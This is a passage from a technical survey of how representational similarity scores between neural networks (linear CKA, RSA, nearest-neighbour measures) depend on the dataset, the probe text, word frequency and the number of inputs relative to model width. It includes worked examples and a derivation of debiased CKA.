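A high similarity score is much less informative when two models agree only in keeping categories separate. Suppose that both models place every category at the same distance from every other, with little variation within each category. Their linear CKA will be close to 1. Each model will also score close to 1 against a table of labels that has a 1 in the column for each input's category and 0 elsewhere. A researcher can compute that comparison in one line of code. If the labels match a model about as well as the other model does, the score between the models is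 evidence of little more than their shared ability to tell the categories apart.

Koepke and colleagues' conclusion that image and text models share coarse categories but not finer structure is thus evidence for convergence at the coarse level and against it at the finer one. Researchers can use nearest-neighbour scores to examine the two levels separately. The level matters in interpretability because a steering vector that separates animals from vehicles may well have a counterpart in a second model that arranges dog breeds completely differently, while a vector that separates terriers from spaniels may not.

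## Whether similarities measured on one image dataset hold on another

Researchers usually compare models on one dataset, often ImageNet, and hope that the result holds for other images. The scores might stay about the same, so that two models with a linear CKA of 0.8 on ImageNet also score about 0.8 on photographs of flowers. Or only the ranking might hold, so that the pairs of models most alike on ImageNet are also most alike on flowers, even if their scores change. Comparing numbers from separate studies requires the scores to hold, but the ranking is enough for finding the model most similar to a given one or claiming that stronger models are more alike.

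Model pairs can keep the same similarity ranking from one dataset to another even when their scores change. For example, if three pairs of models score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 on one dataset and 0.5, 0.35 and 0.2 on another, the two sets of scores correlate perfectly, although every score is at least a third lower on the second dataset.

A second pair of models in the dog-and-car example shows that the ranking can also reverse. The original pair agrees only on the class axis. The new pair agrees on all ten within-class details, but the largest dimension encodes class in one model and brightness, which is unrelated to class, in the other. On the balanced set, the new pair's linear CKA has a numerator of 10 and both sums of squared variances are 91, so the score is 10/91, or 0.11. With dogs alone, the class axis disappears from one model, whose sum falls to 10, and the score rises to 10/√(10 × 91),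 or 0.33.

| Pair of models | Half dogs, half cars | Dogs only |
|---|---|---|
| Agree only on class | 0.89 | 0 |
| Agree only on details | 0.11 | 0.33 |

### Sixty-four models on 23 datasets

To find out how much real models change in this way, Ciernik and colleagues (2025), in *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets*, compared 64 vision models on 23 image datasets. Thirty of the models learned from labelled images (supervised training). Twenty learned from images alone, for example by reconstructing hidden patches (self-supervised training). The other 14 learned to match images with texts. The datasets range from ImageNet to flowers, aircraft, satellite images and medical scans. The procedure has four steps:

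1. Feed up to 10,000 images from one dataset to every model and keep one vector per image from a late layer. Their tests found this number sufficient for stable linear CKA scores on ImageNet.
2. Compute linear CKA for each of the 2,016 possible pairs of models.
3. Repeat this for every dataset, which gives 23 lists of 2,016 scores.
4. Compute the Pearson correlation between the lists for every two datasets, which gives 253 correlations.

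A Pearson correlation does not change if all the scores on one dataset rise by a constant or shrink by a constant factor. The fourth step therefore tests whether the relative similarity of model pairs carries over from one dataset to the other. Comparing the lists directly shows whether the scores themselves carry over.

Similarity scores measured on one image dataset do not hold on another. Many supervised models, for instance, were highly similar on Pets, a dataset of cat and dog breeds, but not on ImageNet. CKA scores on dog breeds were low in the Re-Align competition, but Pets also contains cats, and a single large axis separating the two species could raise the score, as the class axis does in the toy example. Ciernik and colleagues did not test this explanation.

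Ciernik and colleagues also computed the mean and standard deviation of each pair's scores across the datasets. Pairs with a very high or very low mean varied little, while those in the middle varied most. Some of this pattern is arithmetic, because a score between 0 and 1 with mean *m* cannot have a standard deviation above √(*m*(1 − *m*)), which is 0.5 when the mean is 0.5 but 0.3 when it is 0.9. They therefore transformed the scores to stretch out the top of the scale, and the pattern became more pronounced. The transformations do not stretch the bottom of the scale, so the low variation among dissimilar pairs may still partly reflect the limit at 0. A middling score on one dataset is the least reliable guide to the score on another.

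The ranking of model pairs by similarity carries over much better. The average correlation between datasets was 0.756, with a standard deviation of 0.124. If the similarity scores were normally distributed, this average would mean that two randomly chosen pairs of models keep their order on a second dataset about 77% of the time. This is enough for broad statements about groups of models, but many individual comparisons would still reverse.

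Rankings agreed best among datasets that show many kinds of everyday objects. Rankings on aircraft, retinal scans and tissue slides agreed poorly with those on almost every other dataset. Rankings on ImageNet were somewhat inconsistent with those on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, although all three contain everyday objects, perhaps because CIFAR images are much smaller.

### Training objective, architecture and size

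Ciernik and colleagues next calculated the correlations separately for different groups of models. The training objective made the largest difference. Similarities among self-supervised models were the most consistent across datasets, and those between supervised and image–text models were the least consistent. Image–text models had the most similar representations, but their relative similarities were less consistent across datasets than those of self-supervised models.

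Architecture had little effect. Comparisons among convolutional networks were about as consistent as those among transformers, and comparisons between the two types were slightly less consistent. Size had a modest effect, and models of similar size were more consistent than pairs of small and very large ones. The effect of training data is harder to separate from that of the training objective. For example, only image–text models had trained on the largest collections, and every model trained on ImageNet-21k, a version of ImageNet with about 21,000 categories, was supervised.

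As a control, Ciernik and colleagues chose six reference models, one convolutional network and one transformer for each training objective (self-supervised, supervised and image–text). They compared each reference model with all the models in each of these three groups. The similarities to self-supervised models were the most consistent across datasets for every reference model, including the supervised and image–text ones.

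They suggest that supervised and image–text models learn features tied to the categories or descriptions in their training data, and that these features transfer poorly to images outside those categories. Two other explanations they offer are that the layer they used for self-supervised models may be further from the final task than the layer used for the other models, and that self-supervised training covers very different tasks, from solving jigsaw puzzles to matching altered copies of a photograph.

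The variety of tasks could raise the correlation without making any score more stable. Suppose each pair's score on a dataset is a stable value plus independent variation with a standard deviation of 0.1. If the stable values have a standard deviation of 0.2 across pairs, the correlation between two datasets is 0.04/(0.04 + 0.01), or 0.8. If the stable values have a standard deviation of 0.1 instead, the correlation is 0.5. Image–text models all have fairly high scores, which may partly explain their low correlations. The control does not rule this out, because it uses the same groups. The explanation fits supervised models less well, because their scores changed a lot from one dataset to another.

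Ciernik and colleagues repeated the analysis with RSA and with a version of CKA that emphasises nearby inputs. The training objective remained the most important factor with both measures, but some details changed. With the local version of CKA, supervised models were more consistent among themselves than image–text models were.

In a smaller experiment, Ciernik and colleagues compared four convolutional architectures trained on ImageNet with the same four trained on Places-365, a collection of scenes. Similarities among the scene-trained models were more consistent across datasets. They suggest that narrow training leaves fewer possible solutions. If so, consistent similarity may result from specialisation rather than from models converging on a general representation of the world. The evidence is limited because four models form only six pairs.

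### Similarity and accuracy

Ciernik and colleagues also tested a prediction related to the Platonic representation hypothesis, that models with similar representations should perform similarly. They trained a linear classifier on each model's representations of each dataset, then correlated each pair's CKA with the difference between the two models' accuracies. A strong negative correlation means that models with more similar representations tend to have closer accuracies.

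| Type of dataset | Number of datasets | Correlation between CKA and accuracy difference |
|---|---|---|
| Everyday images of many kinds, such as ImageNet | 10 | Varies widely, weakest on ImageNet |
| Everyday images of one kind, such as flowers | 6 | Strongly negative, except for house numbers |
| Specialised, such as satellite and medical images | 4 | Consistently weak |
| Structured, such as textures | 3 | Strongly negative |

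Ciernik and colleagues found many pairs of models that were both accurate on ImageNet but had dissimilar representations. They found no such pairs on the datasets they examined most closely among those with only one kind of image. They suggest that ImageNet photographs offer many clues, including backgrounds, so models can classify them accurately in different ways, while there are fewer ways to tell similar flowers apart. Some of the models had also trained on ImageNet and may have learned features that work only there.

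Ciernik and colleagues conclude that whether the Platonic representation hypothesis holds depends on the dataset. On ImageNet, some accurate models have dissimilar representations. This is good evidence against a version of the hypothesis that applies to all images and all similarity measures. It is weaker evidence against the finding by Huh and colleagues, because that finding concerned nearest neighbours, while the comparison of similarity with accuracy used linear CKA.

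### Subsets and unfamiliar images

Most earlier studies had varied the models and kept the inputs fixed. Brown, Shapiro and colleagues, in *Wild Comparisons* (2024), instead varied the inputs, using images unlike the training data and narrow subsets of the training data. Their measures included CKA and Procrustes distance. According to Ciernik and colleagues, the scores on a subset could differ from those on the full dataset, but the ranking of the models stayed the same. *Wild Comparisons* covered only a few models. The larger comparison also supports distinguishing scores from rankings, but it shows that rankings change considerably between some datasets.

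Xiong and colleagues trained small convolutional networks on ImageNet and compared them using either ImageNet test images or MacaqueITBench, a set of 8,233 images of objects on white backgrounds. They measured centred kernel distance, an unnormalised relative of CKA, on repeated random samples of images and units, and recorded how much the results varied. The variance shrank in a similar way on both datasets as the samples grew, but this does not show that the distances themselves were similar.

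This shows that the distance is about equally easy to estimate on familiar and unfamiliar images, but the distance itself may still differ between them. Xiong and colleagues also used recordings from monkey brains and restricted the images to single classes, such as animals or food. They attribute the remaining differences in variance mainly to differences in the distance itself, which suggests that similarity between brain regions changes with the class of image. The regular pattern in the variance did not extend to CKA, where the effect of adding more images or units differed widely between settings.

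### The assumption that CKA is unaffected by the inputs

Kornblith and colleagues showed that CKA is invariant to rotation and uniform scaling of the activation space when the inputs are held fixed. This does not show that the choice of images has little effect on CKA. *The Triangle of Similarity* (Sirikova and Chan, 2026) nevertheless cites them when it describes the geometric alignment CKA measures as "relatively invariant to input distribution".

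On this assumption, Sirikova and Chan mapped the similarity of their models using 5,000 CIFAR-10 images, even though most of the models had trained on other data. Transformers resembled one another, and convolutional networks formed a looser group. They concluded that architecture is the main predictor of similarity and that this grouping is robust to unfamiliar images. But they present the map only for CIFAR-10, so we can't tell from it whether the grouping would change on other images.

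Ciernik and colleagues saw no obvious grouping by architecture on ImageNet, flowers or tissue slides. The two studies used different models, which could explain the disagreement. All of Sirikova and Chan's self-supervised and image–text models were transformers, so the effects of architecture and training objective are hard to separate. CIFAR-10 was also a risky substitute, because similarities measured on it were inconsistent with those on ImageNet in the larger study.

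Changing the inputs can also alter the similarities between layers of a single network. In *Towards out-of-distribution generalization in large-scale astronomical surveys*, Gondhalekar, Hassan and colleagues (2023) studied networks that estimate properties of the universe from simulated maps. They calculated CKA between the layers of each network on maps from the simulation used for training and on maps from a different simulation.

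One network estimated the density of matter from maps of gas temperature. Its *R*² was 0.99 (1 is perfect) on the familiar simulation but only 0.16 on the other, where CKA between its layers was much higher. The other network used maps of total matter density. It remained accurate on both simulations, and its pattern of CKA scores barely changed. Gondhalekar and colleagues note that the maps of matter density also seemed to differ less between the simulations. The choice of inputs clearly changed the gas-temperature network's scores, but with only two cases, it is hard to tell whether the size of the shift between simulations or the network's failure caused the change.

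### Agreement on single images

A dataset's similarity score combines images on which models agree with images on which they don't. Hosseini, Cheung and colleagues (2026), in *Modulating Cross-Modal Convergence with Single-Stimulus, Intra-Modal Dispersion*, separated the two kinds within the 1,024 Wikipedia image–caption pairs that Huh and colleagues had used. They took four large vision transformers trained in different ways and rotated their representations to match a common average as closely as possible. They call the mean distance between the models' vectors for an image and the average vector that image's dispersion. Dispersion is low when the vision models agree.

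Hosseini and colleagues then compared the vision models with language models, which they had not used to choose the images. They tested images with low dispersion, images with high dispersion and a random selection, and measured alignment with a version of CKA restricted to each input's ten nearest neighbours. Images with low dispersion gave the highest alignment between vision and language, up to about twice that of the other two sets for some vision models.

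Removing only the quarter of images with the highest dispersion raised the alignment for every combination of the four vision models and 12 language models. Removing the quarter with the lowest dispersion lowered it. Both remaining sets contain 768 pairs, so the number of inputs cannot explain the difference. The vision–language alignment measured on these Wikipedia items therefore depends partly on how many of the images are represented similarly across vision models.

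Part of this agreement extends to models not used in the ranking. Hosseini and colleagues calculated dispersion from three of the vision models and correlated it with the fourth model's distance from the average of those three. The correlations ranged from 0.21 to 0.43, depending on which model they left out. All are clearly above zero, but they leave most of the variation between images unexplained.

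Saha, He and Khosla (2026), in *Barycentric alignment for instance-level comparison of neural representations*, used a similar method with many more images. They fitted the rotations on 45,000 ImageNet photographs and measured agreement on 5,000 others as the average cosine similarity between the rotated vectors. Images on which convolutional networks disagreed with one another also tended to produce disagreement among transformers, and the same was true of supervised and self-supervised models. The pattern of agreement among untrained networks was largely unrelated, so how much models agree on an image depends on what they learn and not only on the pixels.

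The images with the highest agreement were clear, typical examples of their category, while those with the lowest were often cluttered or ambiguous. Agreement was also higher for images close to their category's average in the models' representations. This fits the evidence that categories account for much of measured similarity, since a typical image has few unusual details for models to represent differently. Hosseini and colleagues do not establish what the images they selected have in common. If those images are typical in the same way, their higher alignment may largely reflect agreement on categories.

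Saha and colleagues also found that an image's agreement score depends on the images used to fit the rotations. For a category such as birds, they compared scores from rotations fitted only on that category with scores from rotations fitted on many categories, including that one. The two sets of scores correlated highly. When they left the category out of the fitting images, the new scores were largely uncorrelated with the old ones. They describe their measure as independent of the surrounding images, but it is independent only of the other images being scored.

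The same dependence probably affects the ranking by Hosseini and colleagues, who fitted the rotations and calculated dispersion on the same 1,024 images. A photograph that models agree on in that set could rank quite differently in another.

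## How the kind of text changes the similarity between language models

The ranking of vision models by similarity carried over fairly well from one image dataset to another, with an average correlation of 0.756. An early comparison of language models found much weaker agreement between two kinds of text. *Towards Measuring Representational Similarity of Large Language Models* (Klabunde, Ben Amor and colleagues, 2023) compared 11 models of about 7 billion parameters on Winogrande, a set of fill-in-the-blank sentences, and on HumanEval, a set of programming tasks. It applied four similarity measures to the last token's vector in the final layer. Averaged over the measures, the rank correlation between the scores on the two datasets was only 0.34. By Procrustes distance, GPT-J looked typical on Winogrande but stood out as dissimilar from the other models on HumanEval.

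Klabunde and colleagues expected some of this, because the models had trained on different amounts of code. The four measures also ranked the pairs of models differently on Winogrande, where the average rank correlation between measures was 0.35. Changing the text therefore reordered the pairs about as much as changing the measure did. The figure for images is an average over 253 pairs of datasets, many more alike than English sentences and code, so the contrast does not show that language models are less consistent than vision models.

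### Web text, instructions and random characters

The kind of text can also change which layers of two models are most similar. *Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures* (Wolfram and Schein, 2025) compared every layer of 24 language models using mutual kNN with *k* = 10 and last-token pooling. On 2,048 web texts, layers at the same relative depth tended to be the most similar.

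Some of the shared neighbours had little to do with a text's subject. For one article about ice climbing, seven of the ten nearest neighbours were the same in a layer of Llama-3.1-8B and a layer of Gemma-2-9B. Many of those neighbours ended with an invitation to follow someone on Twitter. Deeper layers of the two models shared six of ten, but these were entirely different texts, and Wolfram and Schein found no superficial feature linking them.

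When given strings of 100 random letters, digits and punctuation marks, the models still agreed on many neighbours, but the match between layers at similar depths disappeared. Early and late layers all resembled one another, largely because they grouped strings that ended in the same few characters, while middle layers differed between models. High agreement on these strings therefore reflects little more than the ability to register their last characters.

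Gemma-2-9B and its instruction-tuned version had similar representations at every depth on web text, but their later layers were much less similar on prompts that test whether a model follows instructions. A researcher who used only web text would have missed most of what the tuning changed.

### Near and distant sentences

Wu and Khosla (2026), in *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models*, varied the text more systematically. Their 16 models are eight BERT-style encoders, two versions of GPT-2 and six more recent models of up to 7 billion parameters. They mean-pooled the token vectors in the penultimate layer and compared models with RSA. They defined the distance between two vectors as one minus their correlation, then computed the rank correlation between the two models' lists of distances.

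Ordinary RSA counts every pair of sentences equally, and in a large web sample most pairs have little in common. Neighbourhood-weighted RSA gives more weight to similar sentences:

1. In each model, compute the distance between every two sentences and rank the distances over the whole set. Call the ranks $u_{ij}$ in one model and $v_{ij}$ in the other.
2. Give each pair a weight $W_{ij}$. In the binary version, the weight is 1 if either sentence is among the other's *k* nearest neighbours in at least one model, and 0 otherwise. In the graded version, the weight falls smoothly as the distances grow.
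3. Subtract the weighted average from each set of ranks, which gives $\tilde u_{ij}$ and $\tilde v_{ij}$, and compute the weighted correlation:

$$\frac{\sum_{i<j}W_{ij}\,\tilde u_{ij}\,\tilde v_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{i<j}W_{ij}\,\tilde u_{ij}^2\;\sum_{i<j}W_{ij}\,\tilde v_{ij}^2}}$$

Weighted RSA is the same as ordinary RSA when all pairs have equal weight. On 10,000 sentences from each of two web collections, the version with binary weights gave a similarity of about 0.10 for the 50 nearest neighbours and 0.31 for the 2,000 nearest, compared with about 0.53 over all pairs. Wu and Khosla conclude that models arrange sentences in broadly similar ways, but that the order of distances among close sentences is much less similar.

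The binary scores overstate this contrast because unrelated models do not score 0 on them. Suppose the distances in two models are independent and *k* is very small. About half of the selected pairs are then close in the first model and at a random distance in the second, and the rest are close in the second and at a random distance in the first. With ranks scaled from 0 to 1, the average rank in each model is 0.25 and the correlation is −0.6. The correlation rises to 0 only when all pairs are included. The graded weights avoid this bias because each weight is the product of one factor from each model, so unrelated models score about 0 at every setting. The graded weights produced the same upward pattern, so they are better evidence for the gap. Part of the gap may still come from differences in the range of distances, because small differences in distance are easier to reorder than large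 ones.

Agreement between models was lower on a set of 2,000 short sentences, nearly all six words long, than on either web collection. It stayed lower after Wu and Khosla removed the half of the sentences that earlier researchers had selected for unusual brain responses. Web sentences vary more in length, which may explain part of the difference.

### Sentences that share a property

Researchers can narrow a probe set by choosing sentences that are near each other in a model's own space, or sentences that share a property. Wu and Khosla had one language model write 150 groups of sentences for each of five shared properties, and had another model audit them. Each group has an anchor sentence and 50 others that share its property. RSA within the groups is the average of separate scores, each computed on 50 sentences.

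| What the sentences in a group share | What varies | RSA |
|---|---|---|
| Task or correct answer | Phrasing and framing | 0.52 |
| Meaning | Words and sentence form | 0.50 |
| Discourse context | The sentences within it | 0.46 |
| Relation described | The people or things involved | 0.44 |
| Syntactic form | Content words and meaning | 0.33 |
| Nothing in particular (the anchors) | Everything | 0.48 |

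A property that all the sentences share adds little to the differences between them, so the 0.50 for sentences with the same meaning mainly reflects how similarly the models represent differences in wording and form, not meaning. Most of these scores are close to the 0.48 for unrelated anchors, so the similarity between the models does not come only from distinguishing broad topics. By contrast, CKA was low for the dog photographs selected for disagreement.

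Sentences with the same syntactic form gave the lowest score at every depth, and also under Procrustes analysis and fitted linear maps. Their topics and content words differ, so varied topics alone are not enough to produce high agreement. Differences in form probably contribute to the other scores, and differences in length might too, since sentences built to one pattern will be about equally long. The comparison is also rougher than the table suggests, because the 0.48 is an average over the anchors of all five classes, so the syntactic anchors may already have scored lower than the rest.

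### When both models read altered text

Wu and Khosla altered 750 human-written sentences by rule to test how much agreement between models depends on meaningful language. "Word lists" keep the content words in random order. "Jabberwocky" sentences keep the grammar and function words but replace the content words with invented ones, and "nonword lists" contain only the invented words in random order. Both models read the same text in these tests. In further tests, on 750 generated sentences, one model read the originals while the other read altered versions.

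| First model reads | Second model reads | RSA |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences with one invented word | The same text | 0.48 |
| Word lists | The same text | 0.38 |
| Jabberwocky sentences | The same text | 0.34 |
| Nonword lists | The same text | 0.31 |
| Original sentences | The same text | 0.47 |
| Original sentences | Paraphrases | 0.44 |
| Original sentences | The same words, scrambled | 0.22 |
| Original sentences | Word lists | 0.21 |

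Natural sentences gave the highest agreement when both models read the same text. Agreement on nonword lists was still substantial, at 0.31, for text without meaning or grammar. One possible explanation is that each real word always became the same invented word, so two sentences about a man on a bicycle became two lists that shared invented words. Both models could then represent the same lists as similar by detecting repeated strings, much as they did with the endings of random characters. On a separate set written by people, whose lists mix items from different sentences, the differences among word lists, jabberwocky and nonword lists were smaller.

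The similarity between models was 0.38 when both read word lists and 0.21 when only one did. The two figures come from different sentences, so the gap is only a rough guide, but it shows why the two designs should be interpreted separately. A low score when only one model reads the altered text can mean that the alteration changed that model's vectors, even though two models that both read it might still represent it similarly.

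Scrambling reduced similarity much more than paraphrasing did, even though it keeps all the original words. The models' averaged token vectors must therefore carry shared information about word order or sentence structure. In the first layer, however, scrambled text matched the originals better than paraphrases did, so early layers seem to represent mainly which words are present. Scrambling also removed punctuation, which may explain a little of the drop in later layers.

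### When one model reads a changed meaning

Counterfactual RSA measures sensitivity to a particular change, such as swapping who did what to whom:

1. Model A reads the original sentences $x_1,\dots,x_n$. Compute its distances $D^A_{ij}$ between them.
2. Model B reads the originals and the altered versions $g(x_1),\dots,g(x_n)$. Compute its distance from each original $x_i$ to each altered sentence $g(x_j)$.
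3. Leave out the cases where *i* = *j*, and compute the rank correlation between the two sets of distances.
4. Subtract this from the ordinary RSA between A and B on the originals. A large drop means that the alteration disturbed the match.

Wu and Khosla used 750 pairs of sentences for each of four kinds of change. Reversing the order of sentences, swapping the participants in an event and rearranging embedded clauses barely lowered the similarity score. Changing negation lowered it from 0.43 to 0.18. For example, "Nobody is riding the bicycle on one wheel" becomes a sentence in which a person is riding it. Negation also caused the largest drop when they fitted a linear map or a rotation on the original sentences and applied it unchanged to the altered ones.

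They infer that the shared geometry follows logical meaning and not only shared words. The drop in RSA shows that model B's vectors respond strongly to the change, but it doesn't show whether model A's would respond in the same way, since A never reads the altered sentences. Even a model compared with itself would have an ordinary RSA of 1 and a counterfactual RSA below 1 for any change that reordered its distances. Testing both models on the altered text would show whether they still agreed.

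Small drops are just as hard to interpret. If an alteration moves all of B's vectors equally far in one new direction, unrelated to any difference among the originals, all the distances grow, but their order and the score hardly change. Yet a simple classifier could separate the altered sentences from the originals without error. Swapping "doctor" and "president" also leaves mean pooling with almost the same words to average, so a small drop may reflect the pooling more than how well the models represent events.

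The negation result may also have a simpler explanation. If the originals include both negative and positive sentences and the models separate the two, reversing each sentence moves it to the opposite group. The models could separate the groups just by detecting a word such as "nobody". Against this explanation, Wu and Khosla point out that the drop in similarity is smallest in the first layer and grows through the middle of the network. They also acknowledge that their alterations may change several properties at once.

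### Common and rare words

Models may also agree less on words that are rare in their training data. Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, tested this with common English words, whose frequency is easy to measure. They ordered the words by frequency and took overlapping windows of 500 words. Within each window, they computed mutual kNN with *k* = 10 between language models of up to 4 billion parameters and text-embedding models, which turn a text into one vector for uses such as search. For the language models, they used mean pooling in the middle layer.

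Agreement was consistently higher in windows of more frequent words. The scores fell close to a straight line when Bangachev and colleagues plotted them against one over the square root of frequency:

$$\text{score}\approx a-\frac{b}{\sqrt{f}}$$

They attribute the lower similarity for rarer words to estimation error. A model learns a word's representation from a limited number of examples, and the error in an average typically shrinks with the square root of that number. If each model's vector is a shared part plus its own error, rarer words have larger errors and so less similar neighbours across models. Under the formula, similarity approaches *a* for very frequent words, and a word 100 times rarer than another falls short of *a* by ten times as much, for instance 0.20 instead of 0.02.

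The pattern persisted among words that every model treats as a single token, so the splitting of rare words into pieces cannot explain it. It also persisted among words of one part of speech, which rules out the large share of function words among common words as the explanation. The pattern was somewhat weaker between two language models or two embedding models, though still strong for nearest neighbours. One measure, based on correlations between ten leading directions of each representation, did not show the pattern.

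The fit is good evidence that agreement falls steadily as words get rarer, but weaker evidence for the exact rate or for estimation error as the cause. If the errors in two models are independent, the shortfall in linear CKA should at first grow with the *square* of the error, and so with one over frequency. Yet the straight line against one over the square root of frequency also fitted the CKA scores well. Rare words also tend to be more technical, and frequency in general English only approximates frequency in each model's training data.

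*Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared the predictions of model copies that differed only in their random seed, using models of 14 to 410 million parameters. The copies agreed more on frequent tokens and function words than on rare tokens and content words. For rare tokens, their predictions differed more at the end of training than at the start. This is only indirect evidence that frequency affects the similarity of representations, because it concerns the token a model has to predict, not the representation of a word it has read.

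If the same effect extends from single words to whole texts, a probe set of legal or medical writing will give lower similarity scores than one of everyday prose. Too few training examples of such writing would be enough to cause this, even if the models had the same concepts of law and medicine.

Rare text could also change the slope of a similarity curve. The number of times a word appears in training is roughly proportional to its frequency and to the amount of training text. On the estimation account, four times as much training text would halve both shortfalls in the example, from 0.20 to 0.10 for the rare word and from 0.02 to 0.01 for the common one. The same models would appear to converge ten times as fast on a probe set of rare words as on one of common words. No one has tested this prediction on passages, but it is a reason to match word frequencies before comparing curves from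 different domains.

### Hard and easy problems

Usama and Chang found a different effect on reasoning problems, where models were more similar overall on the problems that few of them solved. The size and direction of this effect varied across the four datasets. CKA was higher on hard problems than on easy ones by 0.110 in science and by 0.084 in questions about common misconceptions, but by only 0.007 in everyday sentence completion. In mathematics the effect reversed, with a CKA of 0.76 on hard problems and 0.89 on easy ones.

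Pooling the datasets also mixes different categories of text. Mathematics problems and sentence completions differ so much that the distance between their representations may dominate CKA, and the hard and easy sets may contain different proportions of each. The results within single datasets are therefore more informative than the pooled scores, although each uses fewer problems.

Usama and Chang suggest that models spread their attention over more of the text when a problem is hard, which makes their representations less distinctive. Attention was more diffuse on problems that fewer models solved, but the measure of diffuseness can reach higher values on longer texts, so length may partly explain this result. For mathematics, they propose that there are few correct ways to do arithmetic, so models that succeed must work alike. They proposed this explanation after seeing the result and say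 it needs a separate test.

Usama and Chang do not report how similar untrained models are on the hard and easy sets separately, which would be an obvious control. If untrained models also scored higher on the hard problems, the difference between the sets would come from the texts and the architecture, not from anything the models had learned about reasoning. Over all 800 problems, randomly initialised models had an average CKA of 0.864, compared with 0.612 for trained ones.

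The much larger drop in CKA between earlier and later stages of processing exceeded 0.40 in 89 of 91 model pairs. The average drop shrank from 0.60 to 0.52 when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning, so the wording of an instruction also affects the result. The later stage's score of 0.274 is hard to reconcile with the average CKA of 0.917 reported for deep layers in the same work. The exact choice of layers evidently matters, and the drop needs replication before anyone treats it as a general boundary between shared and unshared processing.

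### Topic, vocabulary, length and exposure

If two models' representations are less similar on medical abstracts than on news stories, the difference could come from topic, vocabulary or length. The models have also probably read fewer medical abstracts in training. Choosing single-token words, as Bangachev and colleagues did, removes differences in the number of tokens per word, but a word's rarity is still linked to its topic. Scrambling a sentence keeps its vocabulary and topic but makes it unlike almost anything in the training data. Invented words have no meaning, but they are also unfamiliar and likely to split into more tokens.

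Training models from scratch lets researchers vary the training text while keeping the probe set fixed. Parra (2026), in *Language, Not Code Abstraction*, trained 25 small models with the same architecture and tokeniser, five on simple English stories and the rest on four forms of computer code, and compared them on a fixed set of English sentences. From the fifth of 12 layers onwards, linear CKA averaged 0.90 among the models trained on English, and was 0.39 lower between them and the models trained on code. In the first layer, the difference was only 0.06. The topic, vocabulary and length of the probe sentences cannot explain these differences, because every model was given the same sentences.

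Models can still have similar representations of unfamiliar text. Five models trained only on machine code, written as pairs of digits and letters, had an average pairwise CKA of 0.86 on the English sentences. Their representations varied along only about three dimensions, compared with about 26 in the deeper layers of the English models. With so few dimensions, representations can be very similar while encoding very little about a sentence. Parra did not run the reverse test, with code as the probe set, which would show whether the models trained on English also have similar representations of a kind of text they were not trained on.

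## Too few inputs for the width of the model

Two models with nothing in common still get a positive linear CKA, which can be very high when the probe set is small. This happens because linear CKA includes self-pairs, in which an input is paired with itself. An input's dot product with itself is its squared length, which is positive in every model, so self-pairs raise the score however the models arrange their inputs. For the four photographs, self-pairs contributed 100 of the numerator's total of 128.

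### The chance level

Suppose that every entry in both representation matrices is an independent random number from a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. There are *n* inputs, and both models have width *d*. Leaving out the centring, which hardly matters here, the score follows from three steps:

1. In the numerator, a vector's squared length averages *d*, so each self-pair contributes about *d*² and all of them together contribute *nd*². For two different inputs, the dot products in the two models are unrelated, so their product averages zero.
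2. In the denominator, each model's squared norm is the sum of its squared dot products. A self-pair contributes *d*² + 2*d* on average and a pair of different inputs contributes *d*. With *n* self-pairs and *n*(*n* − 1) other pairs, the total is *nd*(*n* + *d* + 1). The two models have the same total, so the product of their norms is also about *nd*(*n* + *d* + 1).
3. Dividing gives

$$\mathrm{CKA}\approx\frac{nd^2}{nd(n+d+1)}=\frac{d}{n+d+1}$$

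Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024), in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, give a version of this formula for models of different widths. For equal widths, unrelated models get these scores:

| Width of both models | 1,000 inputs | 10,000 inputs | 100,000 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 0.51 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| 2,048 | 0.67 | 0.17 | 0.02 |
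| 4,096 | 0.80 | 0.29 | 0.04 |
| 8,192 | 0.89 | 0.45 | 0.08 |

Larger models are usually wider, so with 1,000 inputs this effect alone can produce a similarity curve that rises with model size. It also raises the scores of models that are partly similar. If the true score is *c*, the measured score is roughly *c* + (1 − *c*)*d*/(*n* + *d*). Two models with a true score of 0.25 would score 0.63 at width 1,024 and 0.92 at width 8,192. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* proves that, for a fixed number of inputs and a fixed true similarity, the measured score approaches 1 as width grows.

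The table shows the worst case because it assumes that variance is spread evenly over all dimensions. If some directions vary much more than others, the calculation uses the effective dimension, *D* in Davari and colleagues' formula, instead of the width. The English models that Parra trained had an effective dimension of about 26 in their deeper layers, so with 1,000 inputs the chance level for those layers would be about 0.03, whatever their width.

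The difference matters for the scores Usama and Chang reported on reasoning problems. At a width of 1,024, the worst-case chance level for their 224 easy problems is 0.82, close to the 0.830 they measured. But the later layers of their models scored only 0.274 on all 800 problems, well below the worst case of 0.56, so the effective dimension in those layers must be far smaller than the width. Researchers therefore have to correct for the chance level or measure it, because they can't infer it from a model's width.

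### Leaving out the self-pairs

Debiased CKA removes the self-pairs. Let $\tilde K$ and $\tilde L$ be the two models' tables of dot products between inputs, with the diagonals set to zero, and let **1** be a column of ones. The corrected numerator is

$$H(K,L)=\frac{1}{n(n-3)}\left[\mathrm{tr}(\tilde K\tilde L)+\frac{(\mathbf 1^\top\tilde K\mathbf 1)(\mathbf 1^\top\tilde L\mathbf 1)}{(n-1)(n-2)}-\frac{2}{n-2}\mathbf 1^\top\tilde K\tilde L\mathbf 1\right]$$

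The first term sums the products over pairs of different inputs, and the other two do the centring without reintroducing self-pairs. The debiased score is $H(K,L)/\sqrt{H(K,K)\,H(L,L)}$. It averages about zero for unrelated models, so it is sometimes slightly negative.

For the four photographs, the bracket is 28 + 66.7 − 100 = −5.3 between the models and 138.7 for each model with itself. Debiased CKA is therefore −0.04, compared with 0.47 for ordinary CKA. Both values are correct, but ordinary CKA measures similarity on these four photographs only, while debiased CKA estimates similarity on a larger collection, treating the photographs as a sample from it. Four photographs provide very little information about that collection.

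Murphy and colleagues compared a random matrix with 1,024 rows and 1,024 columns with other random matrices that had the same number of rows and between 10 and 250,000 columns. Ordinary CKA should rise from 0.07 to 0.71 over this range, according to the formula for unequal widths, but debiased CKA stayed at zero in their experiment.

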